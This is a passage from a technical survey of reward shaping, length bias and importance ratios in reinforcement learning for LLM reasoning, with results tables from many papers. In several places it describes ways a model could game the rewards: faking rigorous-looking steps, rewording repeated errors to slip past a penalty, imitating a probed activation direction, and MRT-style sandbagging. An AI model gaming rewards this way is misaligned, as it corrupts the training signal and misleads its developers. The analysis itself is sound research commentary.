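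Accuracy still rose. Zhang and colleagues compared their bonus with the outcome reward alone and with the process reward model ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, which they put into the same formula. Each cell gives the average accuracy in per cent on five science and general reasoning tests, followed by the average on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Outcome reward only | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | With the reasoning bonus |
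|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The bonus added 2 to 4 points over the outcome reward, and it lengthened training for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 44 to 49 hours on four processors. It probably helps partly because the model can learn from groups in which every answer is right, where the outcome reward alone gives no signal.

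The bonus also gives the model something new to exploit. Yang and colleagues warn that models may imitate the surface of rigorous reasoning, for instance by inserting logical connectives, without reasoning rigorously. Zhang and colleagues' formula withholds the bonus from wrong answers, but a right answer padded with impressive-looking steps could still receive it. Zhang and colleagues also report that the trained models reason better, but the judge in that comparison was again DeepSeek-V3.2, and the bonus had trained the models to match its preferences, so the accuracy figures are more independent evidence.

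### SHAPE and its tax on long segments

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, assign credit below the trajectory level, where shaping can do something. They cut each answer into 8 or 16 segments at points where the model is unsure of the next token. At each boundary they make the model answer at once, within about 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The share of correct answers is the potential. Every segment then gets the advantage

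$$A_k=R+\alpha\,\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.3$. The discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. SHAPE also gives more of a segment's credit to tokens where the model was uncertain.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable discount alters the original policy. They want this, because the original objective ignores the cost of tokens. The shaping term can be rewritten as

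$$\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)-(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_{k+1}),$$

which is the gain in potential minus what they call a reasoning tax. A segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75 earns almost 0.25 if it is very short, but only 0.175 at the full discount. If the potential stays at 0.75, a long segment costs 0.075. Over a whole answer the gains cancel and the taxes do not.

With $\alpha$ below 0.5, any correct answer provably scores higher than any wrong one. As with the reasoning bonus, this guarantee only compares single answers, so training can still produce a model that writes shorter text but succeeds slightly less often.

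SHAPE would differ from Ng and colleagues' scheme even with a discount of 1, because each segment receives only its own shaping term. SHAPE's potential measures whether the model could answer now, so the shaping favours steps with quick benefits. A segment that sets up a long calculation may greatly improve the chance of eventual success without making the model any more able to answer immediately. If the potential were the true chance of eventual success, giving each segment only its own term would do no harm, because the term would equal the advantage on average and only enlarge the update.

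The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests and the average number of tokens per answer. MRT (Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) is an earlier method that also estimates success partway through an answer.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1, 6,111 tokens | 51.9, 4,632 tokens | 54.7, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6, 5,416 tokens | 57.1, 4,238 tokens | 59.4, 3,765 tokens |
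| Qwen3-4B | 74.4, 9,650 tokens | 74.2, 8,295 tokens | 77.5, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE scored about 3 points higher than GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens, but training with 8 segments took 17% longer than training with one.

The length-dependent discount accounts for only part of this. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 34.7% with 8,772 tokens under GRPO and 37.1% with 6,164 under SHAPE. With a fixed discount of 0.9 for every segment, it scored 36.5% with 6,955 tokens, so about 70% of the saving remained. When Ai and colleagues made the discount harsher by lowering its minimum to 0.7, answers shrank to 4,580 tokens, but accuracy fell sharply. At that level, long segments can lose reward even when they make real progress. For example, if a segment raises the potential from 7/8 to 1, any discount below 0.875 makes the term negative.

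Ai and colleagues also argue that MRT encourages sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gets into trouble to earn a larger bonus for recovering. They write MRT's advantage as $R+\alpha(R-\Phi(s_k))$. Because $\Phi(s_k)$ depends only on the text before the segment, it is a baseline, and the tokens that caused the trouble get no credit for the later bonus. By the cancellation result, this formula therefore creates no incentive, on average, for drops in potential, although Ai and colleagues did observe them more often late in MRT training.

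### Penalising repeated mistakes

Models in training often settle into making the same mistake on the same problem. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counter this with MEDS, which remembers a model's wrong answers to each problem and sorts them into clusters of similar errors. A wrong answer in a cluster of $n$ loses

$$\min\big(\alpha\log(n+1),\ \beta\big).$$

For two of the three models, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. For the third, they are 0.02 and 0.04. With natural logarithms, the penalty reaches its maximum at a cluster size of seven, so it is the same for common errors and very common ones.

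Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised update, penalising repeated errors never lowers the expected outcome reward. Probabilities sum to 1, so making some wrong answers less likely makes all other answers more likely, including the right ones. The same argument applies to any penalty on wrong answers only, so it is not a reason to penalise repeated ones in particular.

They trained three models with MEDS, which builds on DAPO, and averaged accuracy in per cent over five mathematics tests.

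| Model | Before this training | GRPO | DAPO | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

The headline gain of 4.13 points is measured against Qwen3-1.7B before training, because both GRPO and DAPO made that model worse. The gains over DAPO are 5.9, 0.9 and 3.6 points. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was also 1.2 to 4.4 points higher than with DAPO, which is consistent with the models repeating themselves less.

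In an extra experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues put all wrong answers into one cluster, so that every wrong answer in a group lost the same amount. Standardising the rewards within the group removes a uniform penalty, so the run should have been almost equivalent to plain DAPO. It scored 55.1% against DAPO's 55.6%. If chance can produce a gap of half a point, the 0.9-point gain on this model is weak evidence for MEDS, and the main evidence is the 3.6-point gain on Qwen3-8B, where DAPO had worked well.

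The penalty depends on how well the clusters group similar errors. MEDS builds the clusters from the later layers' internal scores for the first token of the model's final answer. Liu and colleagues compared the clusters with labels from another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two agreed 61.2% of the time on whether a pair of wrong answers showed the same kind of error. Putting all the answers in a single cluster matched the labels 45.2% of the time, which implies that putting each answer in its own cluster would have matched them about 55% of the time. A model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by repeating a mistake in a form that produces different internal scores, for instance by giving a final answer that starts with a different digit.

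MEDS can also reward a wrong answer because its error is rare. This can happen if training keeps groups with no right answer. When three answers in such a group repeat a common error and the fourth makes a rare one, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in the pencil group.

### Rewarding new directions of reasoning

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reward novelty directly but try to restrict it to reasoning. Before training, they record the model's internal activity on problems that need several steps of reasoning and on questions that mostly need recall. The difference between the average activity on each set gives a direction in the model's internal space. Their method, DiRL, uses this direction to sort sampled answers into reasoning and memorisation groups. It then estimates how training on each answer would change the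 model's parameters, and scores a reasoning answer as novel if its change differs from those of the other reasoning answers.

DiRL starts a right answer at +1 and a wrong one at −1. It then adds $\lambda\nu$ if the answer is in the reasoning group and subtracts $\lambda\nu$ if it is in the memorisation group, where $\nu$ is the novelty score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each group. Xia and colleagues give 1.5 as the default for $\lambda$ but list 1.0 in their training settings. At 1.5, a novel wrong answer can score +0.5 while a right answer that looks memorised scores −0.5. At 1.0, both can score 0. The reasoning bonus of Zhang and colleagues can't put a wrong answer above a right one.

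Xia and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared DiRL with GRPO and with G²RL, which rewards novel parameter changes of any kind. The figures are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model and test | GRPO | G²RL | DiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 37.6 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
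| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 53.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 |

Training steps took 13% to 18% longer than with GRPO. The larger model also improved outside mathematics, from 32.3% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On school problems with systematically altered details, it scored 93%, compared with 80% with G²RL, which suggests it had not merely memorised more solutions.

Xia and colleagues also report that 60% of the larger model's answers to the 2025 AIME fell on the reasoning side, compared with 46% under G²RL. This is weaker evidence, because the direction used to classify the answers also determined the reward. A model could learn to write text that produces the right internal activity without reasoning any better. The rescaling can also reward trivial differences, since the most novel answer in the reasoning group gets the full bonus even if it barely differs from the rest. A smaller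 $\lambda$ would limit both problems. At $\lambda = 0.5$, every right answer scores at least +0.5 and every wrong one at most −0.5. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy on the 2025 AIME varied little for $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

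## Does rewarding whole trajectories make reasoning longer, and is the length useful?

Bonuses for concise or novel reasoning depend on a developer's idea of what good reasoning looks like. DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without such bonuses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model learned almost entirely from whether its final answers were right, and that its solutions grew longer as its accuracy rose. Readers have concluded that outcome rewards make reasoning longer, that they make it better structured, and that the extra length makes it more accurate. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a quirk of the loss can lengthen answers without improving them.

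### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program judged accuracy by checking the final answer or running the model's code on test cases, and the format reward was for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. No part of the reward depended on length. DeepSeek also left out neural reward models, partly because models in training learn to exploit them.

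At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average length of its answers to the training problems also rose steadily. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and gives an example in which the model stops mid-equation and goes back over its steps.

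Accuracy and length rising together in this run does not show that longer answers caused the higher accuracy. The best evidence of a causal link comes from an incidental change in settings. DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that step. An answer that is cut off has no final result and scores zero, so the jump suggests that some problems needed more tokens than the old limit allowed. It does not show that the extra tokens in a typical answer were useful.

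### How an outcome reward can lengthen answers

A right answer earns the same outcome reward whether the model reached it directly or after two abandoned attempts. Training can therefore reinforce checking, backtracking and retrying if they make right answers more likely. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time without a final check and 70% of the time with one, and it checks half of its answers. The baseline is its average success rate, 0.65, so checking has an average advantage of +0.05 and not checking has −0.05. Training makes checking more common, even though there is no separate reward for it, and answers get longer.

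On this explanation, length should stop growing when extra checking no longer helps, and it should fall when shorter answers succeed more often. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports such a fall. GRPO training with a limit of 4,096 tokens shortened answers without any length penalty, and accuracy generally stayed the same or improved. Answers cut off at the limit got no reward, so the outcome reward alone favoured shorter ones.

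*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another possible cause of excess length. If a model reaches the right answer and keeps writing, training reinforces the later text too. As with any filler, this effect should cancel out on average, because stopping would have earned the same reward. Overthinking can still spread indirectly. If checking helps when the model is unsure, training strengthens the habit of checking, and the model may then keep checking on problems it has already solved.

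Reasoning can also get longer without uniform credit. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team saw this when they gave some tokens more weight than others.

### Did training teach the model to check its work?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They searched its answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had GPT-4o-mini check for self-reflection to filter out false matches. The base model already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including "Aha" and "wait", and R1-Zero produced it more often. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened an existing behavior, as expected, since the policy gradient can only reinforce text that the model sometimes writes.

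Liu, Chen and colleagues also examined whether self-reflection makes R1-Zero's answers more accurate. They took the problems on which the model reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This is weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may start checking when its working has gone wrong. A fairer test would stop the model from reflecting at points where it was about to, and compare its accuracy with and without the reflection.

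Other measurements also suggest that longer reasoning is not necessarily better organised. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, split the reasoning of four open models into segments and found that wrong answers generally contained more segments than right ones, especially short ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each step raised the model's probability for the correct answer. Only 4% of steps raised it by more than 0.5, and longer solutions had a smaller share of such steps.

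Problem difficulty probably explains part of both patterns, because models make more mistakes and write more on harder problems. The second measurement, like SHAPE's potential, also undervalues steps that help only later. Still, neither result is evidence that longer solutions are better structured.

### What dividing by length does

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a rival explanation for the growth in length. The original GRPO loss averages within each answer first, which divides each token's update by the length of the answer. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in the shorter answer and −0.00058, a tenth of the penalty, in the longer one.

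To see why this lengthens wrong answers, suppose the model has made a mistake that it will never correct. It can stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000, and it fails either way. Without the division, both options would get the same penalty, and the penalties would cancel on average. With the division, stopping gets ten times the penalty of continuing, so continuing becomes more likely. The usual argument that a baseline does no harm fails here, because the length that divides it depends on whether the model stops or continues.

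The effect is reversed for right answers, which should get shorter. When the model is sure to succeed, stopping soon gets ten times as much reinforcement as continuing. The two effects cancel on average if the model chooses a length before the outcome is settled and length does not affect its chances of success. The bias therefore matters most late in an answer, when the outcome is mostly settled.

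*R²PO* (2026) reports a small case that fits this prediction. On 100 school mathematics problems, correct answers stayed at 212 tokens on average during GRPO training, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a model trained with a simpler fine-tuning method produces longer outputs when the training includes wrong answers as well as correct ones. Neither result is strong, because the first rests on few wrong answers and the second could have other causes.

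The bias explains R1-Zero less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the average length in characters of R1-Zero's answers to the 500 problems, leaving out answers that hit the length limit.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Correct answers lengthened as much as wrong ones, although dividing by length should have limited the growth of the correct ones. The comparison is inexact because training also turned many failures on harder problems into successes, and harder problems need longer solutions. Still, equal growth would be surprising if the bias were the main cause of the added length.

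R1-Zero's training run may not have had the bias. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, although the one in the earlier *DeepSeekMath* does. If DeepSeek's software followed the later formula, something else lengthened R1-Zero's answers.

### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides every token's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum answer length, and no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With both methods, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing only with GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and was no less accurate.

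This experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. The early growth still occurred with the correction, so it probably reflects longer answers doing better. The late growth occurred only without the correction, and it brought no benefit. But Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison cannot show that division by length alone caused the late growth.

Correcting the loss seems to change length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers, and finds the same pattern of performance with the original and corrected losses.

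Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they inspected. Each divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. Several teams had used this software to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in length, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, changes the averaging for related reasons. When every answer counts equally, each token in a long answer has little weight. The model then learns too little from good long solutions, and training barely penalizes gibberish and repetition in bad ones. DAPO therefore averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so that a pattern is encouraged or discouraged equally in short and long answers.

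A little of the bias remains because a longer answer increases that total. In a group of 16 answers with 1,000 tokens each, doubling the length of one answer raises the total from 16,000 to 17,000 and lowers each token's weight by 6%. Under the original averaging, the weight of each token in that answer would fall by half.

The DAPO team trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, adding their changes one at a time, and measured its accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

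| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + looser upper limit for clipping | 38 |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| + average over all tokens | 42 |
| + skip problems where all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

The averaging added one point, and the team says it also made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. The two changes to how training treats very long answers together added nine points. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were introduced.

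A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. By default, an answer cut off at the length limit counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480, so an answer with 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

### When the same bias shortens answers

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO has the same problem, even though it never averages token losses. GSPO corrects for stale samples with one ratio per trajectory. A trajectory's importance ratio is the product of its token ratios, so it can become extremely large or small in a long answer. GSPO keeps it in a usable range by taking the $|y|$-th root, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Differentiating this root puts a factor of $1/|y|$ in front of the sum of token gradients, exactly as in GRPO.

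In practice, though, when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, its answers became longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO. They attribute this to clipping. GSPO clips whole answers, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

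The choice of problems also mattered. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training set, answers grew with GSPO too.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the factor. The table compares how much weight the losses give one token in each of two failures.

| Method | Each token's loss is divided by | Weight in a 100-token failure relative to a 1,000-token failure |
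|---|---|---|
| GRPO | length of its own answer | 10 to 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | 1 to 1 |
| DAPO | all tokens in the group | 1 to 1 |
| GSPO | length of its own answer | 10 to 1 |
| LUSPO | number of answers in the group | 1 to 1 |

With LUSPO, answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3,940 tokens, compared with 2,611 with GSPO. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 59.2% to 76.3% on the 2025 AIME.

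Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the model's gains to its longer answers, because these give a model more room to explore. But LUSPO also gives long correct answers more weight in training, and these tend to solve harder problems. The model might have gained as much from that extra weight even if its own answers had not grown longer. Testing whether length itself helps requires varying it more directly.

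### Is the extra length worth having?

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models repeatedly, varying only the type and strength of the length penalty. On most tests of mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. However, Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty did as well as its best penalised version, or slightly better.

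Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers fell. For example, suppose a model with short reasoning gives the right answer to a problem 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time. A model with long reasoning gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six different wrong answers 10% of the time. The second model is less accurate in a single attempt, but its most common answer over many attempts would be the right one.

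The value of extra length therefore depends on how people use the model. For a single answer, moderate length did best in most of these experiments. Longer reasoning is more useful if a user has enough compute to sample many answers and take a vote, though each long answer already takes a lot of compute and sampling multiplies it.

Nohara and colleagues found that as reasoning got longer, the most common answer improved while single answers scattered more widely around it. This also complicates the usual account of overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it as it keeps reasoning. If that were the main problem, the most common answer should get worse with length too.

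### Penalties on the whole trajectory

Since a model does not stop at the best length by itself, developers often add a length penalty to the reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only right answers, with the reward

$$r=r_v\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\bar L}{s}\right)\right).$$

Here $r_v$ is the outcome reward of 0 or 1, $L$ is the length of the answer, and $\bar L$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, a very short one nearly 1 and a very long one just over 0.8. The formula compares lengths only within a problem, so it doesn't penalize answers to hard problems just because those problems need long solutions.

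After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used fewer tokens, with the largest savings on the easiest problems. It used about half as many on school mathematics with similar accuracy. On the MATH test it used 30% fewer and lost 1% in accuracy, and on the 2024 AIME it used 16% fewer and did slightly better.

Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty need not reduce accuracy, but they assume the model can learn to answer every problem correctly. A real model may gain more reward from shorter answers than it loses from a few extra failures, as with the reasoning bonus in the previous section. The penalty also keeps favoring shorter answers as they shrink, because some correct answers will always be longer than average. How long to train therefore matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$.

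Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, used about 200,000 hours of processor time to study what makes such penalties work. Their basic reward is simpler. It gives 1 for a right answer within a target length and 0 for anything else. In the first stage of training, answers shrank quickly, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. In the second, accuracy improved at the new length. Stopping after the first stage would therefore make the penalty look more harmful than it is.

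The test's token limit needs the same care, since a penalty can look like an improvement simply because the test leaves no room for long answers. Wu and colleagues tried a harsher penalty that the developers of Kimi k1.5 had used. It gave the best results when they allowed 2,000 tokens per answer, but it lowered accuracy when they allowed 32,000.

Hard training problems made the models collapse. When a model rarely succeeds, it mostly learns to be brief. GRPO adds to this effect by giving rare successes larger advantages than common ones, so a few short, perhaps lucky, successes can change the model a great deal. Training on problems the model already solved more than half the time was stable and did not reduce accuracy on hard tests.

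Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they left wrong answers out of training. Training then rewarded short right answers but not long right ones, and nothing discouraged short wrong answers. The model learned to treat short answers as correct, and after 400 steps it stopped reasoning. They got the best trade-off by cutting off generation at the target length, so that wrong answers were no longer much longer than right ones.

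With these lessons, they trained seven Qwen3 models and tested them on the 2025 AIME.

| Model | Tokens before → after | Accuracy before → after (%) | Solved at least once in 8 attempts before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14,900 → 8,900 | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 → 36.7 |
| 1.7B | 17,700 → 11,200 | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| 4B-Instruct | 9,100 → 4,800 | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| 4B-Thinking | 20,900 → 16,000 | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 |
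| 8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
| 30B-Instruct | 6,900 → 5,100 | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 → 76.7 |
| 30B-Thinking | 17,300 → 14,800 | 84.2 → 86.3 | 96.7 → 96.7 |

Average accuracy never fell, but the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts dropped for three of the larger models. The test has only 30 problems, so each drop is one or two problems. The drops may be chance, or the models may have stopped doing some long searches that occasionally found the answer.

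Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *DLER*, also found that a crude length penalty can be enough. They simply cut off long answers. Combined with better normalisation of the rewards, looser clipping and a better selection of problems, this shortened answers by over 70% and beat the accuracy of earlier methods. They conclude that when length penalties have reduced accuracy, the cause has usually been the rest of the training method.

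### Penalties on segments and steps

A penalty on total length also penalizes useful steps, so Song and colleagues try to target it better with Group Relative Segment Penalization (GRSP), which counts segments of reasoning instead of tokens. GRSP finds the segment boundaries with a list of keywords, groups the segments by length, and compares the number in each length class with the numbers for other answers in the group. It penalizes an excess of short segments more heavily than an excess of long ones, because short segments had been more typical of wrong answers.

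GRSP adds the penalty to the reward for the whole answer, so it does not give steps separate credit, although Song and colleagues call this step-level supervision. The model learns that answers with many short segments score worse, but the penalty is not applied specifically to the redundant segments.

The savings were small. Song and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Reinforce, an older policy gradient method. LCPO and O1-Pruner penalise total length. Each table cell shows accuracy as a percentage and average length in tokens.

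| Penalty | With GRPO | With Reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9, 3,643 tokens | 64.8, 3,513 tokens |
| LCPO | 63.8, 3,866 tokens | 63.9, 5,009 tokens |
| O1-Pruner | 62.7, 3,579 tokens | 62.6, 3,477 tokens |
| GRSP | 64.6, 3,427 tokens | 64.7, 3,477 tokens |

GRSP shortened answers by 6% with GRPO and by 1% with Reinforce. Accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the scores, there were three fewer right answers out of 1,080 with GRPO and one fewer with Reinforce. The other two penalties lowered accuracy by one to two points and usually shortened answers less than GRSP did, or even lengthened them.

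The two penalties on total length also broke the reasoning into more pieces. With Reinforce, solutions averaged 27 segments without a penalty and 21 with GRSP, but 52 and 142 with the penalties on total length. Song and colleagues think these models compensated for the penalty by rushing through many short steps. When they reversed GRSP's weights so that long segments were penalised most, accuracy rose faster at first and then collapsed. How a penalty treats different kinds of step can therefore affect the structure of the reasoning and the stability of training, even when all tokens share the credit.

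Step-wise Adaptive Penalization (SwAP), the method of Li, Li and colleagues, does give steps separate credit. It takes the median length of the right answers in a group as a target, $L^*$. A right answer of length $L$ above the target gets a total penalty of

$$P=\lambda\,\frac{L-L^*}{L^*},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. SwAP divides $P$ among the steps in proportion to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, where $g_k$ is how much step $k$ raises the log-probability of the correct answer and $\tau$ controls how uneven the split is. It also rewards each step that brings this log-probability to a new high.

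For example, suppose an answer has a useful step with a gain of 1, followed by a useless one with a gain of 0. With $\tau=1$, the useful step gets 27% of the penalty and the useless one gets 73%. If $P$ is 0.5, the reward is about 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 for the useful step and 0 − 0.37 = −0.37 for the useless one.

As in GRPO with process rewards, however, a token's credit also includes the rewards for all later steps. Before normalisation, the tokens of the useful step get +0.87 − 0.37 = +0.5, which includes the whole penalty, and those of the useless step get −0.37. The useful step's credit stays positive because the step is rewarded for progress, not because its own share of the penalty is small.

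Li, Li and colleagues compared SwAP with several methods that control length over the whole trajectory. Laser-D, the most accurate of these on the larger model, gives correct answers a bonus for staying under a target length. The table shows average length and average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests.

| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Before training | Laser-D | SwAP |
|---|---|---|---|
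| 1.5B | 47.7, 9,775 tokens | 50.8, 5,726 tokens | 53.4, 3,486 tokens |
| 7B | 64.2, 8,283 tokens | 66.7, 4,573 tokens | 66.8, 4,072 tokens |

SwAP shortened answers by 64% and 51% and raised accuracy by 5.7 and 2.6 points. Its reductions in length are much larger than GRSP's, but the two methods were measured against different baselines. SwAP's results are relative to its starting models, which already wrote very long answers, before any further training. GRSP's are relative to a model that had the same training without the penalty, and whose answers were less than half as long as those of SwAP's starting models.

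The comparison with Laser-D is more informative about finer penalties, because both methods start from the same models. On the smaller model, SwAP was 2.6 points more accurate and used 39% fewer tokens. On the larger one, it was only 0.1 points more accurate and used 11% fewer tokens. Part of this advantage may come from SwAP's reward for progress, which Laser-D lacks, rather than from dividing the penalty among steps.

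## Is training more stable when updates are also made at trajectory level?

Training can go wrong even when the reward is fine, because a model learns partly from answers it wrote several updates ago. GRPO gives each answer one reward and one advantage, but it corrects for outdated answers token by token. In July 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team argued that this combination makes large models collapse in training, meaning that accuracy falls and does not recover. They proposed applying one correction to each whole answer instead. This leaves rewards and advantages unchanged, so the remark about pencils would still get +1.73.

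### Why samples go stale

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so extra processors can produce more answers at once but cannot make a single long answer finish much sooner. Developers therefore sample a large batch of answers and split it into mini-batches, one for each training step. With every step, the current model differs more from the one that wrote the answers. In asynchronous systems, which generate and train at the same time, several versions of the model can contribute to a single answer.

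A smaller gap exists even before the first step. Developers usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. The two run different low-level code, so their rounding errors differ. As a result, the same parameters give slightly different probabilities in each.

### Importance ratios and clipping

Suppose the model that wrote a batch gave some token a probability of 0.2, and the current model gives it 0.3. The batch contains this token two-thirds as often as samples from the current model would. The importance ratio, 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, corrects for this by counting each occurrence 1.5 times.

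PPO and GRPO compute such a ratio, $w_t$, for every token, and they use it in two ways. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separate the two by writing a token's contribution to the gradient as

$$M_t\cdot A\cdot w_t\cdot g_t,$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $g_t$ is the direction that makes the token more likely. The factor $w_t$ is the correction. The factor $M_t$ is clipping, and it is either 1 or 0. It is 0 if the advantage is positive and $w_t$ is above an upper limit, or if the advantage is negative and $w_t$ is below a lower limit.

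Clipping therefore blocks an update only when earlier updates have already moved the token's probability far in the same direction. With an upper limit of 1.27, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen from 0.2 to more than 0.254. But if a token in a wrong answer has tripled in probability, its ratio stays at 3 and it gets three times the usual penalty.

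The exact correction would use the ratio for the whole answer, because the reward depends on everything in it. That ratio is the product of the token ratios, which makes it extremely volatile. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, and if every token has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few answers would then dominate each update. Using each token's own ratio avoids this but introduces bias, because it ignores the changes to all the other tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places the two ratios at opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance.

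### GSPO and the unit of reward

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, use the ratio for the whole answer but take its $|y_i|$-th root, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

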